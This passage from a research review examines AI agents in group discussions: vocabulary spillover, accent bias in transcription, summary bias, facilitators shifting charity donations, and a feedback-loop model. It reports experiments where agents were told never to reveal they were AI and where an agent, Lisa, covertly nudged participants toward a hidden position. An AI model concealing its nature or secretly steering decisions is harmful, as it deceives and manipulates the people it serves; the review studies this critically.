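| Instructed to copy their partners | No significant change | 0.34 |
| Instructed to keep their own wording | 0.48 | 1.30 |
| Running on a weaker model | 0.725 | 0.46 |

The last column compares how much the agents shaped the ideas in the group's final descriptions, such as whether the figure is an animal or a set of shapes, with how much they shaped the vocabulary. A value above 1 means that they shaped the ideas more. Stubborn agents made agreement harder but influenced the ideas much more. Yielding agents lost influence over the ideas without helping the group to agree.

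With the weaker model, which has 7 billion parameters instead of 32 billion, the group agreed about as well as the one with 18 standard agents. The researchers attribute this to the weaker agents' failure to keep their wording consistent from round to round. That is plausible, though they did not test consistency separately from other differences between the models. The result also means that one third is not a general danger level. Both models belong to the same family, and the share at which agents take over could be quite different in another family.

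The paper reports that agents making up one third of the group contributed 60.7% of the final words. Its formula already adjusts for the number of agents and people, so 50% would mean equal contributions per head. On that reading, each agent contributed about one and a half times as much as each person, which is still an advantage but a smaller one than if 60.7% were the agents' unadjusted share.

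A group can converge on wording that its human members do not much like. In a questionnaire afterwards, members of the group with 18 agents agreed less with the final description than members of the group with 3 (p = 0.004), although the group with 18 agents included only six people. Those six also tended to see the AI as having led (p = 0.06).

It is harder to say how this would carry over to a committee. The game paid people only for matching their partners, so copying the most common description made sense. Members of a hiring panel care about who gets the job, so they have reasons to resist copying. But the terms a panel uses to describe candidates affect what it discusses later. If several AI members always talked about publications and citations, Carla's remark that a candidate is a good mentor might seem beside the point.

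Chen and colleagues suggest using an intermediate share of agents in brainstorming so that the group does not agree too early. This seems premature because the people and agents in their groups with an intermediate share described the figure in different ways, and low similarity between sentences does not show that anyone had better ideas.

### Words that carry over into later conversation

An AI can affect how people talk to each other after they have stopped using it. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, asked 97 people to answer five customer complaints with ChatGPT's help. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to be warm and empathetic with half of them, chosen at random, and to be formal and keep to company guidelines with the other half. Each person then spent about five minutes discussing the work face to face with an interviewer who did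 not know which version they had used.

Anyone discussing complaints will use some of the same words as an assistant that writes about them. To allow for this, the researchers compared each remark with the text the speaker had seen and with text seen by a random person in the other condition. On average, a remark contained 3.00 words from the speaker's own assistant and 2.79 from the other assistant (p = 0.0185), a difference of about one word in every five remarks. A regression that adjusted for the length of the remark and the speaker's habits estimated the increase at 16% (95% interval 1% to 36%).

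The effect is small, and the AI's vocabulary may not be the only cause. The interviewer asked how a customer service team should handle complaints, and someone who has just written five apologetic replies has a good reason to say "sorry" when describing her approach.

In the second experiment, 20 real teams, with 69 people in all, worked on a logic puzzle over video for 40 minutes while an AI "Puzzle Master" spoke to them at fixed intervals. Its messages were recordings, so it could not react to anyone. Some teams got useful hints and others got misleading or irrelevant ones, in either a human-sounding or a robotic voice. The researchers tracked what members called each object in the puzzle before and after the voice named it, and used the objects it had not mentioned as a comparison.

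| Voice and messages | Change in use of the AI's terms for central objects |
|---|---|
| Human-sounding, helpful | +15 percentage points |
| Human-sounding, unhelpful | +11 |
| Robotic, helpful | +6 |
| Robotic, unhelpful | −1 |

These figures, derived from the paper's regression coefficients, suggest that the voice mattered at least as much as the quality of the advice. With five teams per version, the versions could easily rank differently in a repeat. Teams also talked more about whatever the voice had just mentioned (a coefficient of 0.35, p < 0.001), though hints are partly meant to have that effect.

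Teams with the unhelpful robotic voice used words such as "we" more than teams with the unhelpful human-sounding one. Riedl and colleagues think people found it easier to unite against something obviously artificial. The study also reports an effect on how much members shared an understanding of the task, but its statistics are inconsistent. The reported F value of 5.5 would correspond to a p-value of about 0.002, but the paper gives 0.041.

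More important for disclosure, these people knew that the voice was an AI. Most did not trust it much, and 77% did not regard it as a member of the team, but it still changed what they called things. The researchers conclude that exposure is enough to cause this, even without trust. They also accept that a printed instruction sheet would probably have similar effects. Since no team worked without the voice, the experiment cannot show what an AI adds to a team.

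### Members nobody knows are artificial

Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, put 905 people into groups of three for a ten-minute text chat without telling them that AI agents might be present. Each group had one of three tasks: ranking equipment for surviving a winter plane crash, deciding whom a self-driving car should protect, or inventing a film plot. Some groups were entirely human, and in the others agents took one or two of the places. Each agent was either supportive or contrarian. The agents had neutral names like everyone else, wrote casually with occasional mistakes, and had instructions never to reveal that they were AI.

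Psychological safety is the sense that members can take a risk or admit a mistake without the team holding it against them. People in groups of two people and one contrarian agent rated it 0.67 standard deviations lower than people in all-human groups did. Raters who did not know which groups contained agents scored the discussions with a contrarian agent 0.86 standard deviations lower. A single supportive agent improved the discussion by 0.59 standard deviations and had no clear effect on psychological safety.

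The contrarian agents did help people reach better answers in the survival task, which has an expert answer. When people repeated the ranking alone after the discussion, those who had talked with another person and a contrarian agent improved more than members of all-human groups, by 0.85 standard deviations. People who had talked with two supportive agents also improved more, by 0.62, so disagreement cannot be the whole explanation. The result is still awkward for anyone designing a devil's advocate, because the contrarian agents also made people feel less safe. In a team that meets every week, people who feel unsafe may withhold useful information.

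People were very poor at spotting the agents. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined 786 people's guesses about who was AI. The platform, the design and the 905 people enrolled match those of *The Social Blindspot*, so this appears to be a second analysis of the same experiment, not independent confirmation. People labelled 32% of the agents as AI, but also 28% of the humans. Their sensitivity, a standard measure that is zero for someone who cannot tell the difference, was 0.117, with a confidence interval that included zero.

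A statistical model using features of the chat messages identified the agent in 95% of groups with one agent and two people, where guessing would be right a third of the time. The agents used fewer small grammatical words such as "the" and "of", a more varied vocabulary and a more positive tone. People relied instead on how fast someone replied or whether the messages sounded scripted, which were weak clues. A platform might therefore be able to detect agents that its users can't. However, this model had learned from agents with the same instructions as those it had to find, so it might miss an agent with different instructions.

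### Where the interface puts the agent

Even when everyone knows which member is the AI, the software can make it more or less prominent. Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, tested this with 18 pairs of people who already knew each other. Each pair had three discussions of about 12 to 15 minutes over video with a talking agent called Lisa, using a different arrangement each time:

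- In the roundtable version, Lisa appeared at the table with the two people. It could raise a virtual hand or speak during a pause, and they had no controls to stop it.
- In the peripheral version, it appeared smaller and outside the circle. It could raise its hand, but it could speak only after someone had invited it in, and they could send it out again.
- In the breakout version, it was absent from the discussion. Each person could leave to consult a private copy, which had no access to the main conversation.

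The researchers also gave the agent, Lisa, a position to promote without the participants' knowledge. When the pair discussed the layout of a school on Mars, for example, one person initially favoured gyms and mental health spaces and the other favoured laboratories, while Lisa had instructions to nudge both towards cultural and creative spaces.

When the agent shared their space, the pairs cooperated more and examined its suggestions more critically. They also felt that politeness required them to respond to it, which gave it more chances to influence them. When each person used the agent privately, they could decide what to bring back to the discussion, which kept some of its suggestions out. But people also used it to strengthen their own case against their partner, and they didn't notice its persuasion because it looked like support for what they already thought.

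These arrangements differ in both how visible the agent is and how much control people have, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Eighteen pairs of friends and colleagues are also a small basis for predicting how a committee would behave. The finding about private use still deserves attention, because if Ana, Ben and Carla each consult an assistant alone during a budget meeting, each may come back more confident without knowing what the others heard.

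### Does disclosure protect a group?

Disclosure can mean warning a group that some members could be AI agents, identifying those agents, or explaining what they have been instructed to achieve. Chen's players had only the general warning. Riedl's teams and Johnson's pairs knew which voice was artificial, but Johnson's participants did not know what the agent was trying to get them to choose, which might have been the most useful thing to know.

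Some evidence suggests that labelling AI agents helps. After the game, Chen and colleagues showed people nine of their own exchanges and asked whether each partner had been human and how willing they would be to adopt that partner's description. Willingness was 0.46 points lower on a five-point scale when people thought the partner was an AI. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how similar the two descriptions were and how close the partner's was to the group's norm. But people judged for themselves which partners were AI, so they may have disliked a style of description and then concluded that an AI had written it.

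If people apply this kind of caution, they need to know which teammates are AI. In the undisclosed chats, participants judged human teammates to be AI more than a quarter of the time. Ben might discount what Carla says because she types quickly, but accept the same claim from an agent that makes spelling mistakes. Labelling the agents would correct both errors.

Other evidence suggests that the protection is limited. Riedl's teams picked up terms from a voice they knew to be artificial and did not trust. Chen's players knew that agents might be present and still moved towards them. In the group with 18 agents, people were 0.88 points more willing to adopt a description when they thought it came from an AI, though this result is again based on six people.

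People can also be too cautious about what an AI member contributes. In a hidden profile, the AI might be the only member with the deciding fact, perhaps because it has read a document that nobody else opened. A label that made people discount everything it contributed would then lead them to choose the wrong office or the wrong candidate. The group needs a reason to check the AI's claims rather than ignore them.

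*The Social Blindspot* concludes that disclosure alone is insufficient. Yan and colleagues found that the effects of supportive and contrarian agents remained after adjusting for how well each person had identified which teammates were AI. But identification was close to chance, so many of the people with high scores were probably lucky guessers. Comparing them with unlucky guessers is weak evidence of what would happen if an organiser told everyone at the start which teammates were AI. The conclusion may well be right, but the experiment could not test it because it had no condition with disclosure.

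The mechanism in Chen's game suggests a more basic limit of labels, which is that they identify who is speaking but not where the speaker picked up a phrase. Once Ana has adopted the agents' way of describing the options, Ben hears it from her and has no reason to treat it as coming from a machine. If most of the influence spreads this way, the number of agents and how similar they are may matter more than whether they are labelled.

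None of these studies assigned disclosure at random, so none can measure its effect directly. A suitable experiment would give comparable groups the same agents with the same instructions. It would tell some groups nothing about the agents, tell others which members were artificial, and tell the rest what the agents' instructions were as well. It would also need many groups in each condition and a task with a known best answer, to show whether people who know about the agents decide better or merely trust them less.

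## Biases the system learns and decisions it steers

An AI system in a meeting repeatedly makes small choices, such as whose remarks to include in the summary and which proposal to treat as the group's. A learned bias here means a systematic error in whom or what the system gives weight to when making these choices. Steering occurs when the system systematically shifts what groups decide, whether or not anyone intended it.

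Bias and steering can occur separately. A facilitator that keeps crediting Carla's points to Ben is biased, but it hasn't steered the group if the group chooses the office it would have chosen anyway. A facilitator that gets Carla to say that office A is ready to move into may steer the group from B to A without being biased, and the group is better off. Researchers look for bias by comparing the system's output with what people said or meant, and for steering by comparing groups' decisions with those of a control arm.

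Bias can come from how people's statements are recorded, the proxy the system uses, the model's training, or the group's own habits.

### Speech the system mishears

Most of the experiments described so far used typed chat, so the software had an exact record of what people wrote. In a spoken meeting, the LLM usually works from a transcript made by speech-recognition software. The standard measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the person said.

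In 2020, Stanford researchers tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft and found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that the gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary do not explain it.

Newer speech recognisers have not reliably closed such gaps. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. The systems handled mainstream US English well throughout, but performance on some minority accents worsened by as much as 65 percentage points from one generation to the next. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) compared 14 English accents. For several models, results for the best and worst accents differed by more than ten points, and there were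 consistently more errors on Singaporean, Chinese, Scottish and Indian accents.

A ten-point gap in word error rate can cause the system to miss more of the facts that one group contributes. If a fact depends on three words and recognition errors are independent, the speech recogniser gets all three right 86% of the time at an error rate of 5%, but only 61% of the time at 15%. The actual loss is probably smaller, because errors cluster and an LLM can often guess a garbled word from its context.

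Speech recognisers also add words that nobody said. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) found that Whisper-large-v3, a widely used OpenAI model, was the most accurate overall in its test but had a 19% error rate on Indian-accented speech. About half of those errors were added words, mostly because the model repeated itself in loops. With US and Canadian accents, it added less than one word in a hundred. A facilitator that measured participation by counting words could credit an Indian-accented speaker with nearly 10% more words than she had said, and then overlook her when it looked for quiet members.

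Large gaps between accents are avoidable. On *PAREDA* (2026), a set of recorded research discussions, the model Phi-4 had error rates of 8.6% for Australian speakers and 9.0% for Indian speakers. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested models on several British accents and on non-British speakers. The spread in error rates between groups was 1.5 points in one model and 9.4 in another, which got 22.2% of words wrong for Scottish speakers. An organisation could therefore test recognisers on the people who will use them. Average accuracy is a poor substitute. In the call-centre comparison, a model with an average error rate of 9.2% had a larger relative gap between accents than one with an average of 11.2%.

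Wrong attribution may matter more to a facilitator than wrong words. If the transcript attributes Carla's remark to Ben, the facilitator may ask Carla for something she has just said. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) lists wrong attribution among the failures of speech recognition systems and notes that word error rates capture only some of these failures. Errors also do harm when people see them on screen. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) reports that mistakes in automatic subtitles lower ratings of both the speaker and the content.

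### Numbers that stand in for people's views

A proxy can also determine whose opinion counts. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) includes a transcript in which three strangers, under the names Butterfly, Llama and Swan, divide a donation among a rainforest charity, a children's charity and aid for Sudan. The facilitator, GPT-5 mini, asks each of them for three whole numbers, one for each charity in that order.

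Butterfly replied that the last two charities should be the focus but gave no numbers, so the facilitator averaged the other two members' figures and asked everyone to accept the result. Butterfly turned out to want 70% for Sudan, far more than either of the others. Swan had asked for 20% for the rainforest and 40% for each of the other two charities. Swan later wrote "go 40-40-20" and then explained that the 20 was for the rainforest, but the facilitator still recorded 40% for the rainforest and 20% for Sudan. Its last proposal, four seconds before time ran out, gave Sudan 45%. If it had recorded Swan's numbers correctly, Sudan's average would have been 52%.

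One transcript is not enough to establish a systematic error, but a facilitator that always works this way will give less weight to people who explain what they want in words. A system that measures contribution by how much people write also has a bias, toward whoever types most.

Treating agreement as a sign of quality puts dissenters at a disadvantage. The facilitator's instructions were to move the group towards consensus on an exact split, and it told members to suggest changes of about five points instead of large ones so that they could "converge quickly". This made little difference to Llama, who had already accepted the average, but Butterfly was still 18 points away from the proposed share for Sudan.

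### What the model brings from training

Even with a perfect transcript and a sensible goal, a model may summarise some people's views better than others. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions and tested 18 LLMs on summarising them. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. The order of the opinions in the input also affected the results, which is a particular concern in meetings, where the first speaker is often the person in charge.

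Most of these scores came from another model. The researchers asked another 4,500 people to write their opinion and then rate a summary, and trained a small model to predict the ratings. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with 0.20 for the best general-purpose LLM they tried as a judge. That is a clear improvement, but the agreement is still modest. When the small model ranked five LLMs by how well their summaries represented people, its ranking had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking, and a correlation that high would occur by chance about one time in six. The general finding therefore deserves more confidence than any ranking of particular models.

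*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) also cites research in which summaries looked similar in meaning but still suppressed minority views. Having the model work out how common each view is before it writes improved coverage of minority opinions in larger models but worked less consistently in smaller ones.

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes leaving people out from misrepresenting them. The relay misrepresented Dina when it dropped her offer of fewer evening buses, which made her seem less willing to compromise than she was. This kind of error is harder to notice than an omission, because anyone checking whether the summary mentions night workers will find that it does. The paper also cites an earlier study in which older, smaller models favoured left-of-centre opinions when summarising social media posts, though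 current models may not lean the same way.

### Deference the group supplies

A system without any of these faults can still pick up a bias from the group. If some junior members agree with their seniors only in public, an accurate summary of the discussion will overstate how much the group agrees.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that staged this situation with 96 people in South Korea. Each of the 24 groups had three seniors and one junior, assigned at random. The seniors were told to protect the company's stability and could award the junior a bonus. The junior was told to prefer bold choices. The groups chose a team leader and a contractor by text chat, and about 80% of the decisions matched the seniors' preference.

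That figure does not show how much rank contributed. Three of the four members had reason to prefer the cautious option, so a simple majority vote would have produced much the same result. The researchers combined rank and numbers on purpose, because both put pressure on people to comply.

If a facilitator saved a note about such a junior, like the one about Carla going along with Ben, it would record the junior's deference as if it were a preference. A small bias like this can grow from one meeting to the next.

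### Charity donations with and without a facilitator

The transcript with Butterfly and Swan comes from a Google DeepMind experiment that measured both what groups decided and how far they agreed. Parisi and colleagues presented it at FAccT 2026, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The experiment had 879 participants in groups of three (846 different people, since a few took part twice) and resulted in $7,200 of real donations.

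In each of three rounds, group members saw three charities from a list of nine and individually divided a budget among them. They then discussed the division in a text chat for five minutes and individually divided the budget again. Groups that ended closer to agreement had more influence on the real donations, so members had a reason to converge.

The first study compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini in 68 groups. All three had the same one-sentence instruction to help the group reach consensus. The second study used Gemini in 225 groups and compared two strategies with having no facilitator. One strategy was to summarise the discussion and point out common ground. The other, which the paper calls principles-based, was to watch for six problems, such as hasty agreement or uneven participation, and respond to them, usually with a question. Both prompts included an instruction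 that the model not introduce its own ideas. Every group experienced all three conditions in random order.

| Second study, per round | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain in consensus score (0 to 100) | 7.1 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Median final consensus score | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Change in the share for Global Fund for Women | (baseline) | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
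| Variance in members' number of turns | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Agreement with "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Words written by the three members | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words written by the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |

Neither strategy improved consensus significantly. There was hardly any room for improvement, because at least half of the unaided discussions ended in complete agreement.

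The decisions did change, with Global Fund for Women receiving a smaller share under either kind of facilitator (p < 0.001). Its share fell by 5.5 percentage points, about a sixth of what it would get from an equal split among three charities. Across both studies, the fund still received $838, slightly more than one ninth of the money.

Participants preferred having a facilitator. Across the two strategies, the most common reason, given in 196 comments, was that it made the discussion more inclusive, although people who chose the summariser mentioned its recaps more often, and people who chose the principles-based version mentioned its questions more often. Participation was no more equal, even though the principles-based facilitator chose 251 times to invite quieter members to contribute. Ratings given straight after each round also showed no gain in feeling heard. The sense of inclusion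 appears only in participants' written explanations of their preferences.

Counting turns is a crude measure of inclusion. If a facilitator repeats a quiet member's only remark, the remark may get more attention without her speaking again, so people could have been right to feel included. Parisi and colleagues also claim that participants trusted the process more with a facilitator. This claim has little support, because none of the survey questions they list is about trust.

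In the first study, people preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini to Haiku, although these two wrote more than twice as much as Haiku. Gemini averaged 539 words a round, while the three people together wrote 116. Developers often train and select models on people's preferences, and doing so here would have favoured the facilitators that wrote the most.

### How a summary could move a decision

Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators moved money through anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to shift towards a number they have recently seen. In a busy chat, people may barely notice an extreme proposal. If a facilitator restates it alongside the others, people read it again, and it begins to look like one of the group's established options.

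In another example from their transcripts, Bear, Alligator and Badger had to divide money between two animal charities and housing for orphans. Bear proposed 40% for each animal charity and 20% for the orphans. Alligator had given the animal charities half each but was willing to change. Gemini's next message set out both proposals, and nine seconds later Bear offered to go to 50% each too. Gemini repeated the 50/50/0 split in each of its next four messages. By then everyone had accepted it, less than three minutes into the discussion.

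Gemini did ask twice whether anyone wanted to keep something for the orphans. A group this fond of animals might also have made the same choice on its own, so the transcript shows how anchoring could work but not that it changed the result.

Anchoring alone does not explain why the women's fund lost money. Suppose three people want to give it 40%, 40% and 10%, an average of 30%. If the facilitator repeats the 10% and the other two move a quarter of the way towards it, the average falls to 25%. But if the outlier had wanted 70%, the same process would have raised the average from 50% to 55%. The average falls consistently only if low proposals are more common than high ones, facilitators repeat them more often, or people find them more persuasive.

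The summariser also produced the smaller of the two shifts, which is surprising if repeated summaries were the main cause. The difference between the strategies may be due to chance, or questions may have an effect of their own. The principles-based facilitator's most frequent diagnosis was that people agreed without giving reasons. In one group without a facilitator, a member called the women's fund too vague. Asking people to justify their choices might bring out more doubts of that kind, but nobody has tested this.

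The statistical evidence for the shift is moderately strong. Parisi and colleagues planned the experiment around consensus and describe the steering analysis as exploratory. With nine charities and two strategies, they had 18 chances to find a difference, and about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. A p-value below 0.001 would remain significant after a strict correction for 18 comparisons. However, members of a group finished with nearly identical allocations, so three members provide little more evidence than one. If the test counted them separately, accounting for their similarity could raise a p-value of 0.001 to about 0.06.

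The first study is weaker evidence of steering because it had no groups without a facilitator. The paper reports that Gemini increased donations to the International Fund for Animal Welfare, but that result depends on comparing the first study's participants with different people in the second study.

It is also unclear how the results would carry over to real disputes, because everyone in these groups saw the same information and had little to gain from opposing the others. The shifts were larger for charities where people's allocations varied more, which suggests that steering could be stronger where opinions differ. There was no correct share for the women's fund, so the experiment cannot show whether the facilitators made decisions worse. A single group could not have noticed the shift, because it appears only in averages over many groups.

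### Helping the junior member disagree

Lee and colleagues tried two ways of supporting the junior. Each group had one discussion without AI and one with it. In 12 groups, a GPT-4o agent read the chat and questioned the majority's view after every eight messages. In the other 12 groups, it did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel, so they could not tell whether an objection came from the AI or from the junior.

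| Juniors' averages | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments plus relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (1 to 7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The private channel had the opposite of its intended effect. Seniors often dismissed the agent's messages because they came from an AI. This did not hurt the junior when the objection was the agent's own, but a junior who had sent an idea through the agent had to watch the others ignore it and also lost the credit for it. Some juniors also found it hard to follow the discussion while writing to the agent and waiting for its next turn.

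Juniors with the private channel typed about 23% more than without AI, although the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A system that measured influence by how much people typed would have counted the channel as a success, but these juniors rated their own influence at 2.4 out of 7.

The counterarguments worked better. They made juniors more satisfied without reducing their sense of safety, whereas contrarian agents posing as people had made team members feel less safe. The agent's open labelling and gentle, questioning style may explain the difference. Each version had only 12 juniors, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

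The juniors were happier with the outcomes, even though the final decisions remained largely the same and still mostly went the seniors' way. As in the charity experiment, the process felt better without giving people measurably more influence. That could be worthwhile if it encouraged juniors to speak up in later meetings, but a single session cannot show this. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring each member to reply briefly to a counterargument before the vote, so that seniors could not ignore it.

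### Adding a viewpoint that nobody holds

Supporting dissenters does not help if nobody in the group disagrees. In *Consensus or Diversity?* (2026), Xia, Wang and colleagues built an agent that introduces views from outside the group. They sorted the answers of more than 12,000 people in a Dutch climate survey into clusters, and an LLM turned each cluster into a persona with a background, attitudes and typical arguments. During a discussion, the agent chose the persona whose perspective seemed most clearly missing. It then posted a card describing that persona and raised objections from its point of view, using evidence from a prepared set of documents.

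They tested it on 16 master's students in four groups. Each group discussed two policies, one requiring homeowners to make their buildings more energy efficient and the other expanding offshore wind power. The group used the persona agent for one policy and, for the other, an agent that summarised the discussion and looked for common ground. The chat paused every two and a half minutes so that the agent could post.

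The researchers studied group polarisation, in which people who already lean one way become more extreme after talking to each other. With the summariser, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. This was clearest in a group where three of the four members opposed the policy. With the personas, most groups moved towards the middle.

Four groups are too few for firm conclusions, and Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive. Each group discussed a different policy with each agent, so the topic could account for some of the difference. No group had a discussion without AI, so the summariser may have encouraged polarisation or merely failed to prevent it. Students reported learning more from the personas but did not report more respect or empathy for people who disagreed. The summariser result still deserves a larger test, because many facilitators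 summarise and look for common ground by default.

The persona agent can introduce bias too. An LLM decides which view is missing and speaks for people who are not there to correct it. Using real survey answers helps because someone can compare the persona with what people in that cluster said.

### The problem of false balance

Efforts to equalise voices can create false balance, making a question look more evenly divided than it is. If 57 of the 60 residents want to keep the last bus, a facilitator that gives both sides equal space misleads everyone about what residents want. It is worse to give equal space to the engineer and to someone who has not inspected the bridge when they disagree about whether it is safe. Moving a group towards the middle is not necessarily an improvement, because the group may have had good reasons for its original position.

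Xia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can specify the right mix of views before a discussion without already making a judgement about the issue. This applies to their own agent, which has to decide which missing view deserves to be heard.

One reply is that fair representation can be proportional instead of equal. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) discusses a formal version called justified representation. In the usual definition, with *n* people and *k* places, whenever at least *n*/*k* people all support the same opinion, the selection must include an opinion that at least one of them supports. With 60 residents and a summary of six opinions, the threshold is ten people, so ten night workers who agree with Dina would qualify, but three people who want to scrap the last bus would not.

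This guarantee is fairly weak. According to the paper, when a system selects seven opinions, two very popular ones may be enough to meet the guarantee, so the other five could be anything, including opinions similar to those two. Designers can add further rules or have the summary show how many people hold each view. A persona card could likewise show what share of the survey its cluster represents.

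Proportional representation suits preferences better than facts. In the office example, only Carla knows that A is ready to move into, so a rule that required several people to agree with her would leave out the decisive fact. A facilitator should therefore weight preferences by how many people share them, and factual claims by whether they are relevant and true. However, it cannot always tell the two apart. When Ben says that the landlord of office A is reliable, he may be reporting a record of prompt repairs or just saying that he likes the man.

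## Feedback loops between the system and the group

A feedback loop occurs when a system's output changes the behaviour from which it takes its next input. For example, an AI facilitator might give one view slightly too much space in a summary. If people then talk more about that view, the next summary will draw on a discussion that the first one skewed. Any system that acts on a live event and then reads the result has a feedback loop. The loop does harm if it enlarges errors and runs often enough before the group decides.

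Within an event, the system reacts to discussion it has already shaped. Across events, it learns from records of decisions it helped the group make, either when its makers retrain it or when it updates its own notes. Loops on both timescales can be reinforcing, making departures from the starting point grow, or corrective, making them shrink.

| | Reinforcing | Corrective |
|---|---|---|
| Within an event | A summary opens with the most discussed option, people reply to the summary, and the option's lead grows | A facilitator questions the quietest member, she speaks, and it stops asking her |
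| Across events | An assistant notes that Carla goes along with Ben, stops asking for her view, and hears even less from her | An assistant notes that Carla had no chance to speak, asks her first next time, and then drops the note |

### A model of one meeting

The following model is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a real meeting. A group is discussing two views, A and B, and *x* is A's share of the discussion. The facilitator posts a summary that gives A a share *g* of the space:

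g = x^k / (x^k + (1 − x)^k)

People take part of their cue from the summary, so A's share of the next stretch of discussion is

next x = (1 − c)x + cg

The formula for *g* raises the odds of A against B in the discussion to the power *k*. If A has 55% of the talk, its odds are about 1.22 to 1. With *k* = 2, the odds in the summary are 1.22², or about 1.49 to 1, which gives A 60% of the space. With *c* = 0.5, A's share of the discussion then moves halfway from 55% to 60%, to 57.5%, and the next summary starts from that share.

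| A's share after | 0 steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| *k* = 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| *k* = 2 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

With *k* = 2, if A starts with a slim lead, it takes up four fifths of the discussion after five steps and 99% after ten, even though nobody has offered a new argument for it.

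To see why everything turns on whether *k* is above 1, suppose A's share is ½ + *d*, where *d* is small. Near an even split, the summary multiplies the lead by about *k*, giving A a share of ½ + *kd*. The next share of the discussion is therefore about

½ + [1 + c(k − 1)]d

The lead grows if *k* is above 1, because the bracket is then above 1, and shrinks if *k* is below 1. An exactly even split stays even for any *k*, but when *k* is above 1 it is unstable, because any accidental lead will grow, such as one caused by a misheard remark or by who happened to speak first. The value of *c* affects only how fast the lead changes.

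### What *k* and *c* stand for

For a real facilitator, *k* describes how much its summaries exaggerate or dampen the balance of the discussion. A proportional summary has *k* = 1. One that reports "the group's main view" and gives the other views a clause at the end has a *k* well above 1. Anyone with transcripts could estimate *k* by counting how much of the discussion and how much of the summary each view gets. If a view with 60% of the discussion typically gets 75% of the summary, its odds have gone from 1.5 to 3, and *k* is about 2.7. The finding that LLM summaries tend to under-represent minority positions suggests that values above 1 are common. The Habermas Machine's revised statements, which gave minorities extra weight, behaved more like a system with *k* below 1.

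*c* measures how far people follow the facilitator's emphasis. It would be low in a group that ignores the facilitator and higher in one that treats its summary as the agenda. Researchers can't estimate *c* from transcripts alone, because people might have discussed the emphasized view anyway. They would have to vary the emphasis of summaries at random and measure what people talked about next. The facilitation trials only compared having a facilitator with having none, so they don't provide an estimate of *c*.

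Making *k* as low as possible can understate the majority's support. At *k* = 0, both views get equal space, which produces the false balance of the bus example. The view that 57 of the 60 residents hold starts with 95% of the discussion and, with *c* = 0.5, falls to 73% after one summary and 61% after two. The loop is corrective in the technical sense, but the lead it reduces reflects what residents want.

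The model leaves out important parts of a real discussion. It has no facts or reasons, so Carla can't change the course of the discussion by revealing that office A is ready to move into. In the model, everyone is equally easy to influence and there are only two views, so it can't show a third one disappearing. It also counts talk as support, but a panel may spend most of its time on a candidate because it is finding reasons to reject her. The model does show that a facilitator can turn a small imbalance into a large one without favouring either side, just by paying more attention to whichever view is ahead.

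A system that adjusts its own behaviour to a proxy can make this worse. Suppose a bandit algorithm chooses between posting questions and summaries, and counts a choice as successful if members then express agreement. Summaries of the leading view produce agreement, so the algorithm posts more of them. These make the leading view more prominent, which produces more agreement. With Ana, Ben and Carla, the algorithm would record many successes as they moved towards choosing office B.

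### Retraining on decisions the system has shaped

A loop across events is slower, and a single group may never see it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues set out the main theory of such loops in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the resulting cycle, in which developers fit a model, its release changes the data, and they have to fit it again.

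The theory needs four terms:

- θ stands for the model's parameters.
- The distribution map, D(θ), gives the data that would arise with that model in use.
- The loss, ℓ(z; θ), measures the model's error on a single case *z*.
- The performative risk, PR(θ), is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is measured for each model on the data that model produces. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one produces, so retraining it returns the same model.

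Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures the model's influence as the most the data can shift per unit change in the parameters. The other two numbers are properties of the loss function. A high γ means the data pin down the best parameters firmly, and a high β means the slope of the loss can change abruptly. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, five rounds leave at most about 3% of the original distance.

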